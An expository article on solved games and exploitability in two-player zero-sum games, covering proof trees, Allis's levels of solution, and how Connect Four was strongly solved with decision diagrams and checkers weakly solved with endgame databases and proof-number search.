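# Solved games as proof that a player cannot be exploited

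## What has to be shown before a player can be called unexploitable

In game theory, a player is unexploitable when no opponent, however much that opponent knows about how it plays, can do better against it than against perfect play. Nobody has such a player for most games that people play. The few exceptions are called solved games. Researchers have used computers to work out how to play Connect Four, checkers and Go on very small boards so that a player always gets at least the best result it can force. Within a small stated tolerance, they have done the same for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Chess and full-sized Go remain unsolved, although programs beat the best human players at both years ago. A program that beats everyone it meets may still have a weakness that none of them found, and solving a game requires ruling that out.

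The games covered here have two players and are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) is limited to such games because they leave no room for cooperation. "The worst that can happen" has a clear meaning when a player faces a single opponent whose interests are exactly opposed.

### Value, best response and exploitability

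A strategy is a complete rule for play: it fixes what to do in every situation a player can face, possibly at random with set probabilities. Once both players have a strategy, the average result follows. Write u(s, t) for what the first player gets on average when she uses strategy s and her opponent uses t. A cautious first player would work out, for each s, the worst that any t could do to her, and choose the s with the best worst case. Her opponent can reason the same way from his side. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations give the same number:

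v = max over s of (min over t of u(s, t)) = min over t of (max over s of u(s, t))

This number v is the game value, the result each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The best response to s is the opponent strategy that holds s to its lowest average result. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure a strategy by its shortfall against that opponent:

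exploitability of s = v − (min over t of u(s, t))

The shortfall can't be negative, since v is already the best worst case there is. If it is zero, the player is unexploitable.

Rock-paper-scissors treats both players alike, so its value is 0. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%. At one unit a round, that is an average profit of 0.1 units a round. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. An opponent who mixes the three gets a weighted average of those results, which cannot exceed 0.1, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 units a round.

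A rock-paper-scissors player who throws each shape a third of the time has zero exploitability, but as Timbers and colleagues point out, that player only ties with someone who always throws rock. Being unexploitable guarantees a player against loss but is a poor way to make a profit. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game used in research, they matched a nearly perfect strategy against a weak learned one, and the stronger strategy won only about 30% of the possible winnings.

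Many games favour one seat, so researchers usually average the shortfall over both. The first player's value is the second player's value with the sign reversed, so the two values cancel in the sum, and the average shortfall is half the total that the best responses win in the two seats. Researchers can therefore measure how exploitable a player is without knowing the value of the game.

### Why wins and failed attacks do not settle it

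Exploitability is defined by the worst case over all opponents, including those nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who wins 0.1 a round from a player has established a lower bound of 0.1 on its exploitability, because the best response must do at least as well. A failed attempt shows almost nothing about what a better opponent would win. Proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers every possible reply, like the three-line calculation for rock-paper-scissors.

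In no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, match results can differ greatly from exploitability. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The margin in each match between the three best programs of 2016 was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind, poker's unit of stake, per game (mbb/g). Lisý and Bowling then built a fairly crude attacker with access to the strategy under test. It calculates the exact probability of each of the 1,326 private hands the program could hold, and picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. It won several big blinds per game. Every program they tested was far more exploitable than a player who folds every hand immediately, which loses 750 mbb/g.

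Those winnings are still only lower bounds on exploitability. The attacker plays legal poker, so it can't win more than the best response, but it may win much less. Lisý and Bowling also ran it against a player who calls every bet regardless of the cards, whose true exploitability they put at about 50 big blinds per game. The attacker won nothing when it could only fold or call, 34 big blinds per game when it could make large bets throughout, and 49 when it bet only in the last two rounds. Someone who saw only the first result might have thought this highly exploitable player was sound.

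Attackers that learn have the same limitation. Timbers and colleagues trained one against their own copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. In chess, the attacker beat a version from early in training but failed against every later one, even though the chess program could beat the engine Stockfish only up to level 5. Timbers and colleagues attribute the failures to the attacker never winning a game by accident, which left it nothing to learn from. Using several attackers helps somewhat. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with systems of thousands of agents, trains three attackers by different methods and keeps the best result, but still labels it a lower bound.

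The rules also have to be stated exactly. In Go, the learned attacker won easily, but only because the computer's scoring counted dead stones left on the board at the end as live. Human players would have removed those stones, and AlphaZero would have won.

In games such as chess or checkers, the existence of a losing line matters, but the size of the shortfall isn't very informative. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time.

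### Proof trees

In one game small enough to solve by hand, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player takes one, leaving three. If her opponent takes one, she takes the remaining two. If he takes two, she takes the last. He has no other replies, so this proves that she can always win.

A proof that a player can force a win gives one move for her at each of her turns and covers every legal reply by her opponent. A tree of positions built this way is called a proof tree. The game can go in five different ways, and the proof tree contains two of them. The other three require the first player to make a move that her strategy never makes, so she can ignore them. Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, describe the same structure as a move such that for every reply there is a move, and so on until the win.

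Allis labels every position true, false or unknown, where "true" means that the claimed result holds. A position is true if the player defending the claim is to move and at least one continuation is true, or if the opponent is to move and all continuations are true. If the opponent is to move and at least one continuation is unknown but none is false, the position stays unknown. In the counter game, a first player who had looked only at the reply "take one" would therefore not have proved her claim, however many games she had won that way.

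Leaving out the proved player's alternatives greatly reduces the work. If each side has ten moves at every turn and a game lasts 20 ply (a ply is one move by one player), there are 10^20 ways to play it, and a proof tree needs about 10^10 of them. The reduction varies widely between games. A certificate is a strategy together with a checkable bound on what any opponent can gain, and Heule and Rothkrantz count the positions for which it must store a move. For qubic, which is four-in-a-row in a 4×4×4 cube, they give 2,929 positions out of an estimated 10^30. For the board game awari, the count is about 9 × 10^11 out of 10^12, or nearly all of them.

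Proving a win takes one tree. Proving a draw takes two, one to show that the first player can avoid losing and another to show that the second player can too. Games with scores work in much the same way. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, van der Werf and Winands found that the first player wins by 8 points on a 4×6 board. They needed one search to prove that she gets at least 8 and a second to prove that she gets no more. On the 5×5 board she takes all 25 points, the most possible, so the first proof was enough.

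### Three things "solved" can mean

Allis separated three levels of solution, and they certify quite different things about an actual player.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has established the value of the starting position. This does not prove that any particular player is unexploitable. For instance, mathematicians know that the first player can win the board game Hex, but they don't have a winning strategy for large boards. Allis notes that a program with this kind of solution might not be able to play.

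A weak solution also requires a strategy for each side that secures at least the game's value from the starting position "under reasonable resources". This meant a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes a move. Without this limit, chess would count as weakly solved, since searching the entire game tree would work given enough time. A player with a weak solution never loses a match in which each player takes each side equally often.

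An unexploitable player may not win many games. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw, so the proof tree of a player who has weakly solved the game only has to show that she gets at least a draw, even after her opponent blunders and gives her a chance to win. In a game that one side can force a win, the guarantee is empty for the other side. The second player in the counter game could resign before her first move and still achieve the game value. Definitions also differ on which players need a strategy. Heule and Rothkrantz, following an earlier author, require one only for the first player, while Allis requires one for both.

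A strong solution gives the value and a strategy for every legal position. A player with a strong solution can therefore win whenever an opponent blunders into a lost position, but the solution does not rank one drawing move above another. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men’s Morris* (2014) adds a way to choose, among equally good moves, those that give a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong.

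A player with a weak solution for both seats already has zero exploitability, so that extra skill cannot lower it. Allis counted a game as solved if it was at least weakly solved. The survey talk *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023) still uses "solved" in that sense unless otherwise stated.

### Hidden cards

Checkers and Go are games of perfect information, which means both players see everything that has happened. Poker players don't, so proof trees of the kind above don't work for poker. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with Kuhn poker, a toy game played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and there is at most one bet, of one more chip.

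Suppose the first player has the queen and passes, and her opponent bets. He has either the jack or the king, and she can't tell which. These two states of the game therefore belong to one information set, and her strategy must prescribe the same action, or the same probability of each action, in both. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, while folding loses one. If he never bluffs with the jack, she should fold, and her situation is worth −1. If he bets the jack as often as the king, calling breaks even on average, and her situation is worth 0. Its value therefore depends on how he would play both cards, including the one he doesn't have.

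A position in the middle of a poker game thus has no single value, and Bowling and colleagues conclude that "strongly solved" is not well defined for such games. The start of the game still has a unique value, so the two weaker levels are still well defined. The problem comes from hidden information, since games with chance alone can be strongly solved. The longer version of the article, *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (2017), gives the example of hypergammon, a backgammon variant with three checkers a side, which its inventor, Hugh Sconyers, strongly solved. Heule and Rothkrantz had written that nobody can compute a game value where chance or hidden information matters much, which was too pessimistic about both.

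In games with hidden information, the goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same average result, called the game value, and each strategy in the pair guarantees its player at least that average against any opponent. Finding an equilibrium therefore weakly solves the game. In an ε-equilibrium, each player can gain at most ε by changing alone. Bowling and colleagues found one for limit hold'em with an ε so small that a human lifetime of play could not reliably reveal it, so they call the game "essentially weakly solved".

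The value of a poker game is a real number, whereas checkers has only win, loss and draw. Bowling and colleagues put the dealer's value in limit hold'em between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). The lower figure is what their dealer strategy earns against its best response, and the upper figure is the most that any dealer can win from their strategy for the other seat. The guarantee applies to the average over many games, so an unexploitable poker player can still lose any particular session.

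## Evaluating every position: Connect Four

The most complete certificate for a game is a table with the value of every position that can arise. Connect Four has had one since 2025. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and each disc falls to the lowest empty square in its column. The first player to get four of their own discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. If all 42 squares fill without such a line, the game is a draw.

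On 1 October 1988, James Allen announced in an internet newsgroup that the first player can force a win. Victor Allis independently found the same result and announced it 15 days later. Allen's program had checked about 6 billion positions by brute force. Allis's master's thesis, *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four* (1988), describes a program that uses rules to determine a position's outcome without playing it out.

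### A rule that replaces search

The rows are numbered 1 to 6 from the bottom. If the first player is to move and every column has an even number of empty squares, her opponent can answer each of her moves in the same column, where there will always be room. If he always does, she gets the remaining odd-numbered squares and he gets the even-numbered ones. Claimeven is Allis's name for the rule that lets a player claim an even square this way.

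One of Allis's examples has eight discs on the board. The centre column is full, with the second player's discs in rows 1, 3 and 5 and the first player's in rows 2, 4 and 6. In the column to its left she has the bottom square and he has the one above it. The other 34 squares are empty, but if he keeps answering in the same column, she can't win:

- In every column the two players' discs alternate, so she has no vertical line.
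- A horizontal line of four on a board seven squares wide must cross the centre column. He has the centre square in the odd rows and every other square in the even rows.
- A diagonal line of four passes through two even rows. She has even-row squares only in the centre column, so she can get at most one of the two she needs.

He is therefore sure of at least a draw, and nobody has to search the remaining moves to prove it.

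He can't play like this from the first move, because she would get the whole bottom row. She can also use the same counting against him. Suppose she needs one more square to complete a line, and that square is in row 3 of a column where only row 1 is filled. If he plays in row 2, she wins by playing above him, so he has to avoid that column, which has five empty squares. Because five is odd, it is his turn when every other column has an even number of empty squares. From then on, she can answer each of his moves in the same column, and unless he completes a line first, he eventually has to play in row 2.

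Allis's program, VICTOR, had nine such rules, each with a proof. The board has 69 possible lines of four. VICTOR listed those that the opponent could still complete and looked for a set of rules that blocked them all, without two rules requiring different answers to the same move. If any line stayed open, it drew no conclusion. Allis insisted on proofs because sensible advice can fail. He gives four rules for tic-tac-toe (win if you can, block if you must, prefer the centre, then prefer corners) and a game in which a player who follows them loses.

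On the standard board, the rules were enough to show that the second player gets at least a draw if the first player starts anywhere but the centre. They were not enough for a centre opening, so Allis added a search that looked further ahead wherever the rules did not settle the position. Computing the winning lines took about 350 hours of processor time on two workstations. These lines show that the first player wins by starting in the centre, although two expert players had felt that the second player could at least draw. In many of the winning positions, only one move keeps the win.

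VICTOR could choose a winning move within a few seconds, using a database of about half a million positions and the rules for the rest. That made it unexploitable as first player, but the database covered only the positions it needed for its own winning lines.

In *John's Connect Four Playground*, Tromp describes extending this to every position. He computed the value of all positions after eight ply, which took about 40,000 hours on workstations. A search from a later position finishes within seconds, and a search from an earlier one only has to reach the eighth ply. The University of Alberta's *Solved Games* credits him with a strong solution. He still had no table of every position, an idea Allis had dismissed in 1988 because it would need at least 4 terabytes of memory.

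### The forward and backward passes

*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 CONNECTFOUR on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes how the full table was built in two passes. The forward pass starts from the empty board and plays every legal move from every unfinished position, one ply at a time. There are 7 positions after one ply and 49 after two, but only 238 after three, because different move orders can lead to the same position. The first finished games appear at ply 7. The number of positions peaks at about 497 billion at ply 33 and falls to about 1.5 billion full boards at ply 42. The total across all plies is 4,531,985,219,092.

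The backward pass assigns the values, starting from the full boards. This method, known as retrograde analysis, was already in use for chess endings when Allis wrote, and it also produced the endgame databases for checkers. A finished game is easy to label: if the last disc completed a line, the player whose turn comes next has lost. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) scores such a position −1 and a full board with no line 0, and notes that a finished position worth +1 to the player to move doesn't arise in normal play. Böck's program then labels each ply from the one after it, always from the point of view of the player to move:

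- A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- It is drawn if no move does that but at least one leads to a draw.
- It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, or if the opponent has already completed a line.

The counter game from the previous section, where players take one or two counters and whoever takes the last one wins, illustrates these rules. Every move makes the pile smaller, so the backward pass starts at zero counters and works up. The last column of the table covers a version of the game in which a player who faces three counters may declare a draw.

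| Counters left | A move leaves | Player to move | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (game over) | lost | lost |
| 1 | 0 | won | won |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | won | won |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | lost | drawn |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | won | drawn |

With three counters left, both moves leave the opponent in a winning position, so the player to move loses. A player with four counters left therefore wins, as before. Under the extra rule, three counters is a draw, so the best a player with four can do is also a draw.

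In Connect Four, one step back from the full board is ply 41, where one square is empty. Böck counts about 7.8 billion positions there. The first player has already won 4.3 billion of them. In the rest, the second player has only one move, which wins in 1.0 billion positions and draws in 2.5 billion. The empty board is another 41 steps back.

### Storing sets instead of positions

A program that handled these positions one at a time would need 43.8 terabytes of memory just to list them, according to *Symbolic Classification of General Two-Player Games*, the 2008 paper by Edelkamp and Kissmann that first gave the exact count. They used binary decision diagrams instead, and so did Böck.

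A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that describes a whole set of positions. To check whether a position is in the set, a program starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each answer about the board until it reaches 1 (in the set) or 0 (not in it). To keep the chart small, the program removes any question whose two answers lead to the same place and merges identical parts. It can also combine two diagrams directly, or use one diagram to compute another that holds every position one move earlier. Each step of the forward or backward pass can therefore process billions of positions without listing any of them.

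The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the questions. Edelkamp and Kissmann (2011), in *On the Complexity of BDDs for State Space Search*, give an example that amounts to n pairs of switches, where the set contains every setting with both switches on in at least one pair. If the questions cover one pair after another, the diagram needs 2n + 2 nodes (the questions plus the two endpoints). If they cover the first switch of every pair before any of the second switches, the diagram has to keep track of all the earlier answers and needs 2^(n+1) nodes. For 20 pairs, the first order needs 42 nodes and the second needs about 2.1 million.

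How a program encodes the board also matters. The standard encoding uses 85 yes-or-no variables: two for each square, to record whether it is empty or whose disc it holds, and one for whose turn it is. Böck's encoding uses 50, seven for each column and one for the turn. In each column, it marks the lowest free square with a 1 and everything above it with a 0. Below the mark, 1 stands for the first player's disc and 0 for the second player's. A column with the first player's disc at the bottom and the second player's on top of it reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 from the bottom up. A column has only six squares, but the seventh digit allows a full column to have a mark too.

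With the standard encoding, Böck's program ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB, but with the shorter one it solved the game in 47 hours on a single core of a consumer processor. Edelkamp and Kissmann had also run short of memory in 2008, when they could not complete the backward pass with 16 GB. In *Symbolic and Explicit Search Hybrid through Perfect Hash Functions*, Edelkamp, Kissmann and Rohte (2014) designed a program that switches to handling positions individually when the diagrams fill the memory. According to Böck, they estimated that it would take 93 days on a machine with 192 GB.

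The finished table takes up 89.6 GB and stores only the won and lost positions, since any other legal position is a draw. The values are much harder to compress than the positions. A single diagram of about 60 million nodes describes all 4.5 trillion legal positions, but the values at ply 27 alone take more than 1.1 billion nodes.

The table confirms that the first player wins by opening in the centre. For the other openings, Allis had shown only that the second player gets at least a draw. The table shows that the first player draws by opening in either column next to the centre and loses by opening in any of the four outer columns. With an additional search, Böck found that a second player who holds out as long as possible loses at ply 41, with one square still empty.

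Three computations agree on the number of positions. Edelkamp and Kissmann obtained it in about 15 hours with decision diagrams, and they report that Tromp obtained it in about 10,000 hours by going through positions individually. Böck's program reproduced it in a little over two hours. Tromp's count is the stronger check on Böck's because their methods have so little in common, but it checks only the forward pass. Böck reports that the values in his table agree with the partial solution from 2014.

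### Search, an opening database or a full table

Each of these programs divides the work differently between preparation and play.

| Approach | Computed beforehand | Stored | Work during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allis's rules and database | about 350 hours | about 500,000 positions | a few seconds a move at most, as first player |
| Search alone, with Böck's program | nothing | nothing | 128 seconds for the empty board |
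| Tromp's opening database | about 40,000 hours | values at ply 8 | seconds for any position |
| Böck's full table | 47 hours | 89.6 GB | looking up each possible move |

The computing times come from very different computers. Böck evaluated all 184,275 positions at ply 8 in just over five hours, using 16 cores and his own table.

A player can be unexploitable without the full table. A modern computer with nothing stored can find a winning first move from the empty board in two minutes, which is within the "several minutes a move" that Allis's later definition of a solved game allows. The table cuts that search to 9.2 seconds.

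The table also gives the value of positions that a perfect player would never reach. Edelkamp and Kissmann suggest using such a classification to replay real matches and flag each move that changes the value of the game, because that move was a mistake.

In Connect Four, a table of wins, draws and losses is all a player needs to choose her moves, even though it doesn't show how far away a win is. Every move fills a square, so a player who always moves to a position that is lost for her opponent must win before the board is full. In a game where positions can repeat, she might keep returning to the same positions without ever winning.

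Edelkamp and Kissmann also ran a program that estimates values by sampling many possible games, using the part of the table they had computed. On their scale, 100 is a certain win for the first player, which is the correct value for the empty board. The program ranked the centre opening, the correct move, first within 300 samples, in less than ten seconds. After nearly 100,000 samples and about two and a half hours, it still rated the empty board at only 18.3.

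### Where the diagrams become too large

Connect Four is difficult for decision diagrams because of the rule that ends the game. Edelkamp and Kissmann proved that if play continued after someone had four in a row, the diagram for each ply would grow no faster than the fifth power of the number of squares. But in the standard encoding, the diagram that tests for four in a row grows exponentially with the shorter side of the board, whatever the order of the questions.

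Their proof uses the pairs of switches again. If any order of the squares is split into an earlier and a later half, many squares in the earlier half will have neighbours in the later half, and the diagram has to keep track of each of those squares until it reaches the neighbour. The growth rate they could prove is only about 1.1 for each extra row or column of the shorter side, which is too low to rule out any board that people play on. Their measurements are more discouraging, because with the squares ordered column by column, the diagram grew steadily with extra columns but exponentially with extra rows.

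Böck removed the positions with a completed line one possible line at a time, which avoided building the whole test as one diagram. The running time still depended more on the shape of the board than on the number of positions. His program counted about 4.2 × 10^17 positions on a board 13 columns wide and 4 rows high in around two hours. The 7×7 board has 161,965,120,344,045 positions, less than a two-thousandth as many, but counting them took almost 45 hours.

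The 7×7 board is the natural next step, with about 36 times as many positions as the standard one. Tromp showed by search that it is a draw, and Böck counted its positions but did not evaluate them. Counting them took 109.5 GB of memory. For the standard board, counting took 27.4 GB and solving needed a 128 GB machine, so a full 7×7 table would probably need several times the memory Böck had.

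## Joining a forward search to endgame databases: checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, roughly 110 million times as many as Connect Four. Some of these cannot arise in play, such as 12 kings against 12 kings, but even one percent of them would be far too many to store in a table. In 2007, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta announced a weak solution, consisting of a proof that perfect play ends in a draw and a program that never loses from the starting position.

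In the version they solved, Black and White start with 12 pieces each on the dark squares of an 8×8 board, and Black moves first. Checkers, the ordinary pieces, move one square diagonally forward. A checker that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. Captures are mandatory, and a player who can't move loses.

The team worked from both ends of the game, using a database for the last part so that the search only had to get as far as the database. Neither a table nor a search would have been enough alone. A table of every position would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. For a search from the start, the team made deliberately optimistic assumptions: a game of 70 ply, of which 23 are captures that leave no choice, with eight possible moves at each of the other 47. That gives 8^47 ways to play. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in game-playing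 programs, skips lines that can't change the result. At best, it would examine about the square root of that number, or about 10^21 positions, which would still take more than a lifetime.

### All positions with ten pieces or fewer

The database holds the value of all 39,271,258,813,439 positions with at most 10 pieces on the board. That is less than a ten-millionth of all checkers positions, but more than eight times the number in Böck's Connect Four table.

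Working backwards, as in Connect Four, requires finishing the positions that a move can lead to before the positions it starts from. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, describe how the rules supply such an order:

- Captured pieces never return, so positions with nine pieces come before positions with ten.
- A checker can become a king but a king can't become a checker, so positions with more kings come first.
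- Checkers can't retreat, so positions whose most advanced checker is on the seventh rank come before those where it is on the sixth.

This ordering divided the positions with five pieces on each side into 630 slices. The program computed the largest slice together with its mirror image, a total of 171 billion positions.

Kings can move back and forth within a slice, so one backward pass is not enough. The program first handles captures, which settle more than 60% of the positions, and then moves by the leading checkers, which take the game into finished slices. After that it goes over the remaining positions repeatedly, marking wins and losses by the same rules as in Connect Four. Some slices needed more than 180 passes. Once a pass changes nothing, the positions still unmarked are draws, because neither player can force a win from them.

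The whole database fits into 237 GB, an average of 154 positions per byte. The program saves space by discarding the value of every position in which either side could capture, since it can recompute that value from the others. Such positions make up about three quarters of a typical slice. The program stores the remaining values as the lengths of runs of wins, losses and draws.

The team saved more space by leaving out the number of moves to each win. This has a drawback in checkers that it did not have in Connect Four, where positions cannot repeat because every move fills a square. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their playing program, Chinook, could reach a won position with ten pieces and keep repeating positions without winning, although they had not seen this happen. *The 7-Piece Perfect Play Lookup Database for the Game of Checkers*, by Trice and Dodgen, describes a smaller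 database that does include the distances. The longest win they found takes 253 ply. A player who only has to avoid losing doesn't need the distances, because repeating positions leads to a draw.

### Proof-number search

The forward search has to build a proof tree, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which unsolved position to examine next. This choice can determine whether the search settles a claim quickly or examines millions of irrelevant positions. Allis and two colleagues developed proof-number search to make this choice.

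Each position in the tree gets two numbers. As *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) defines them, the proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions that would have to turn out true to prove the claim, and the disproof number is the smallest number that would have to turn out false to disprove it. An unexamined position has 1 for both. A position already known to be true has a proof number of 0 and an infinite disproof number, and a false one has the reverse. The program calculates the numbers for earlier positions from those for later ones:

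- If the player defending the claim is to move, she needs only one good move. The proof number is the smallest among the continuations, and the disproof number is the sum of theirs.
- If her opponent is to move, she needs an answer to everything. The proof number is the sum, and the disproof number is the smallest.

Suppose the claim is that the first player can get at least a draw. She has two moves, A and B. Her opponent has three replies to A and two to B, and the program has not yet examined any of the five resulting positions. Proving the claim through A requires showing that it holds in all three positions after A. Proving it through B requires only two positions, so the starting position has a proof number of 2. Its disproof number is also 2, since her opponent needs one winning reply to each move.

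From the start, the search follows the smallest proof number when she is to move and the smallest disproof number when her opponent is. It goes to B and picks one of the two tied replies. Suppose she then has only one legal move, a capture, and her opponent has three replies to it. Proving this branch now requires proving three positions, and the other reply to B requires one more, so B's proof number rises to 4. A now has the smaller proof number, so the search switches to it. If the first position it examines there is a loss for her, A has failed and the search returns to B.

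| What the program knows | A (proof, disproof) | B (proof, disproof) | Start (proof, disproof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two ply | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Three replies to the capture after B | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| One reply to A wins for her opponent | ∞, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |

Proof-number search suits games like checkers, in which a player often has only one legal move. In *An Update on Game Tree Research*, Kishimoto and Mueller (2014) point out that searching to a uniform depth is a poor way to find proofs, because a long line in which most moves are forced may be much easier to prove than a short one with many choices. A forced move adds nothing to the proof number, so proof-number search can follow such a line deep into the tree.

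*On Computation Complexity of True Proof Number Search* (2021) gives these rules for trees, in which only one sequence of moves leads to each position. In checkers, different move orders can lead to the same position, so adding the numbers may count the same work twice. This error can misdirect the search, but it can't make the program accept a false claim, because the program accepts a claim only when its proof number is 0, which requires a proof of every position the claim depends on.

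The plain version keeps the whole tree in memory, which soon runs out. A variant called depth-first proof-number search (df-pn) avoids this by staying in one part of the tree for as long as possible. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) explains that df-pn sets a limit on both numbers and backs up only when one of them reaches its limit. In the example, the search enters B when B's proof number is 2 and A's is 3. It can stay below B until B's number reaches 4, because A is not the better choice before then. The program stores only the current line and whatever earlier results fit in a fixed-size table. It recomputes any dropped result that it needs again.

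### Proving an outline first

The team used proof-number search at two levels. One program, the manager, stored the proof in progress and selected positions to examine next, often several hundred at a time. It sent them to solver programs on other computers, about 50 on average in the final year. The team started the manager with a line of play that human experts considered best. The manager solved the last position in that line first and worked back. This saved time, but the proof doesn't depend on the experts being right.

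A solver first ran Chinook for about 15 seconds. Chinook searched 17 to 23 ply ahead with alpha-beta and returned a score estimating who was ahead and by how much. Occasionally it found a proven win or loss. If it didn't, the solver could spend another 100 seconds on df-pn, which tried to find a proof that ended in the database or in a repetition. *Solving Checkers*, the 2005 report by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues on the first opening they solved, explains that the solver tried the easier proof first. If the player to move seemed well ahead, it tried to prove that she had at least a draw. This was often all the manager needed, since the team expected checkers to be a draw.

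The manager also used the scores to postpone work. Proving that a hopeless position is lost can take a long time, and the finished proof may not need that result. The manager therefore began with a threshold of 125 points, where a checker is worth 100. It treated any position scoring 125 or more as a win and any position scoring −125 or less as a loss, and completed the proof tree on that assumption. This tree was only an outline, because the scores could be wrong. The manager then raised the threshold by 5 points, repaired the tree, and repeated these steps until no possible score was high enough to count as a win without proof.

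A position with a score of 160, for example, counts as a win in the first eight rounds. When the threshold reaches 165, the manager has to determine its true value, but only if the proof still depends on that position, since the manager may have found a better move elsewhere by then.

Most of the effort went into replacing these assumptions with proofs. Schaeffer and colleagues began with the White Doctor opening in November 2003. They had the outline for a threshold of 125 after one month, but did not finish the last unresolved positions until January 2005, partly because they had to correct mistakes along the way. Even the assumed wins and losses that human experts would have considered obvious took work to prove, because a losing player can delay, for instance by giving away a checker, and the program has to follow every delay until it reaches the database. Reading the database from disk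 was also so slow that processor use rarely rose above 10%.

### Nineteen openings

Proving a draw takes two proof trees, one for each side. The team divided both trees by the game's first three moves. There are roughly 300 ways to play these moves, but more than 100 are duplicates that reach the same position in a different order. The team needed to solve only 19 of these sequences.

Checkers players number the dark squares from 1 to 32 and write a move as its starting and ending squares. If Black opens with 09-13, White has seven possible replies. If White plays 22-17, Black has to capture with 13-22, and the team proved that the resulting position is a draw. White can therefore hold Black to a draw by answering 09-13 with 22-17.

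The other six replies might still have been better for White. To rule that out, the team only had to prove that one Black answer to each, such as 05-09 against 21-17 or 10-15 against 22-18, gives Black at least a draw. They did not have to find out whether Black could win, because White would then choose 22-17 instead. Together, the results for all seven replies show that 09-13 leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly.

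That completes Black's tree, but one of Black's six other first moves might win. For each of them, White needs one reply that leads to at most a draw for Black.

| Black's first move | White's replies covered | What the team needed to prove for Black | Three-move openings | Positions sent to solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09-13 | all seven | exactly a draw | 7 | 6.7 million |
| 09-14 | 23-18 | at most a draw | 1 | 2.2 million |
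| 10-14 | 23-18 | at most a draw | 1 | 1.3 million |
| 10-15 | 22-18 | at most a draw | 1 | 0.5 million |
| 11-15 | 22-18 | at most a draw | 1 | 0.9 million |
| 11-16 | 23-19 | at most a draw | 1 | 2.0 million |
| 12-16 | 24-19 | at most a draw | 7 | 0.9 million |

For five of the six, White's reply forces Black to capture, so a single opening is enough. For the last, 12-16, the reply 23-19 would also have forced a capture and left just one opening, but human analysts considered that line a win for Black, and the team's preliminary analysis agreed. The team therefore chose 24-19, which leaves Black seven possible moves. Even so, all seven openings together took less work than the single one for 09-14.

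In 2005, the team expected to need about 50 openings, but the final proof used 19. It didn't need the White Doctor, which had taken more than a year to solve. That opening begins 10-14 22-18, and the proof instead uses White's reply 23-18 to show that 10-14 doesn't win. The proof also didn't need 09-13 21-17 06-09, which the University of Alberta's *News* page lists as the fourth opening solved. Black needs only one good answer to 21-17, and the proof uses 05-09.

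The solvers examined about 10 million positions in a typical search, and the manager's stored tree has about 10 million positions. The team therefore estimates the whole forward search at around 10^14 positions, or one for every five million in the game. This total includes repeat visits, so the number of different positions is smaller. The longest line in the manager's tree is 154 ply. A solver may have searched another 20 ply or more beyond it before reaching the database, where the result could depend on several hundred further ply.

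The work began in 1989 with databases of up to four pieces. By 1996, the team had covered every position with up to eight pieces, but they stopped because the problem was still too hard. They started again in 2001, when computers had improved so much that rebuilding the eight-piece database took one month instead of seven years. They finished the ten-piece database in 2005. *Computers Solve Checkers*, in Scientific American, reports that the program traced the last branches of the proof on 27 April 2007.

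### A program that never loses

If the computation is correct, the resulting program can play either colour from the standard starting position and get at least a draw against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

For the certificate, the team stored only the manager's part of the proof, because storing every line until it reaches the database would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a game goes beyond the stored part, the solver searches again for the way to the database. This takes about two minutes, well within Allis's limit of several minutes a move. Playing the strategy therefore requires the stored tree, the database and a working solver.

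Like any weak solution of a drawn game, this one guarantees the program only a draw, even when an opponent blunders. Chinook can still look for a win with its ordinary search and the database, but no proof guarantees that it will find one.

The guarantee also applies to games that start from the standard position, which serious players rarely use. In most tournaments, a random draw decides the first three moves. Chang, a journalist reporting on the proof in 2007, wrote that the team had solved 21 of the 156 openings in use. In the other 135, the program may start from a position that the proof doesn't cover. A solved opening isn't necessarily a draw, either. Black loses after 12-16 24-19 09-13, for example. Tournament players therefore play each opening twice, changing sides, so that perfect play in both games would give an even score.

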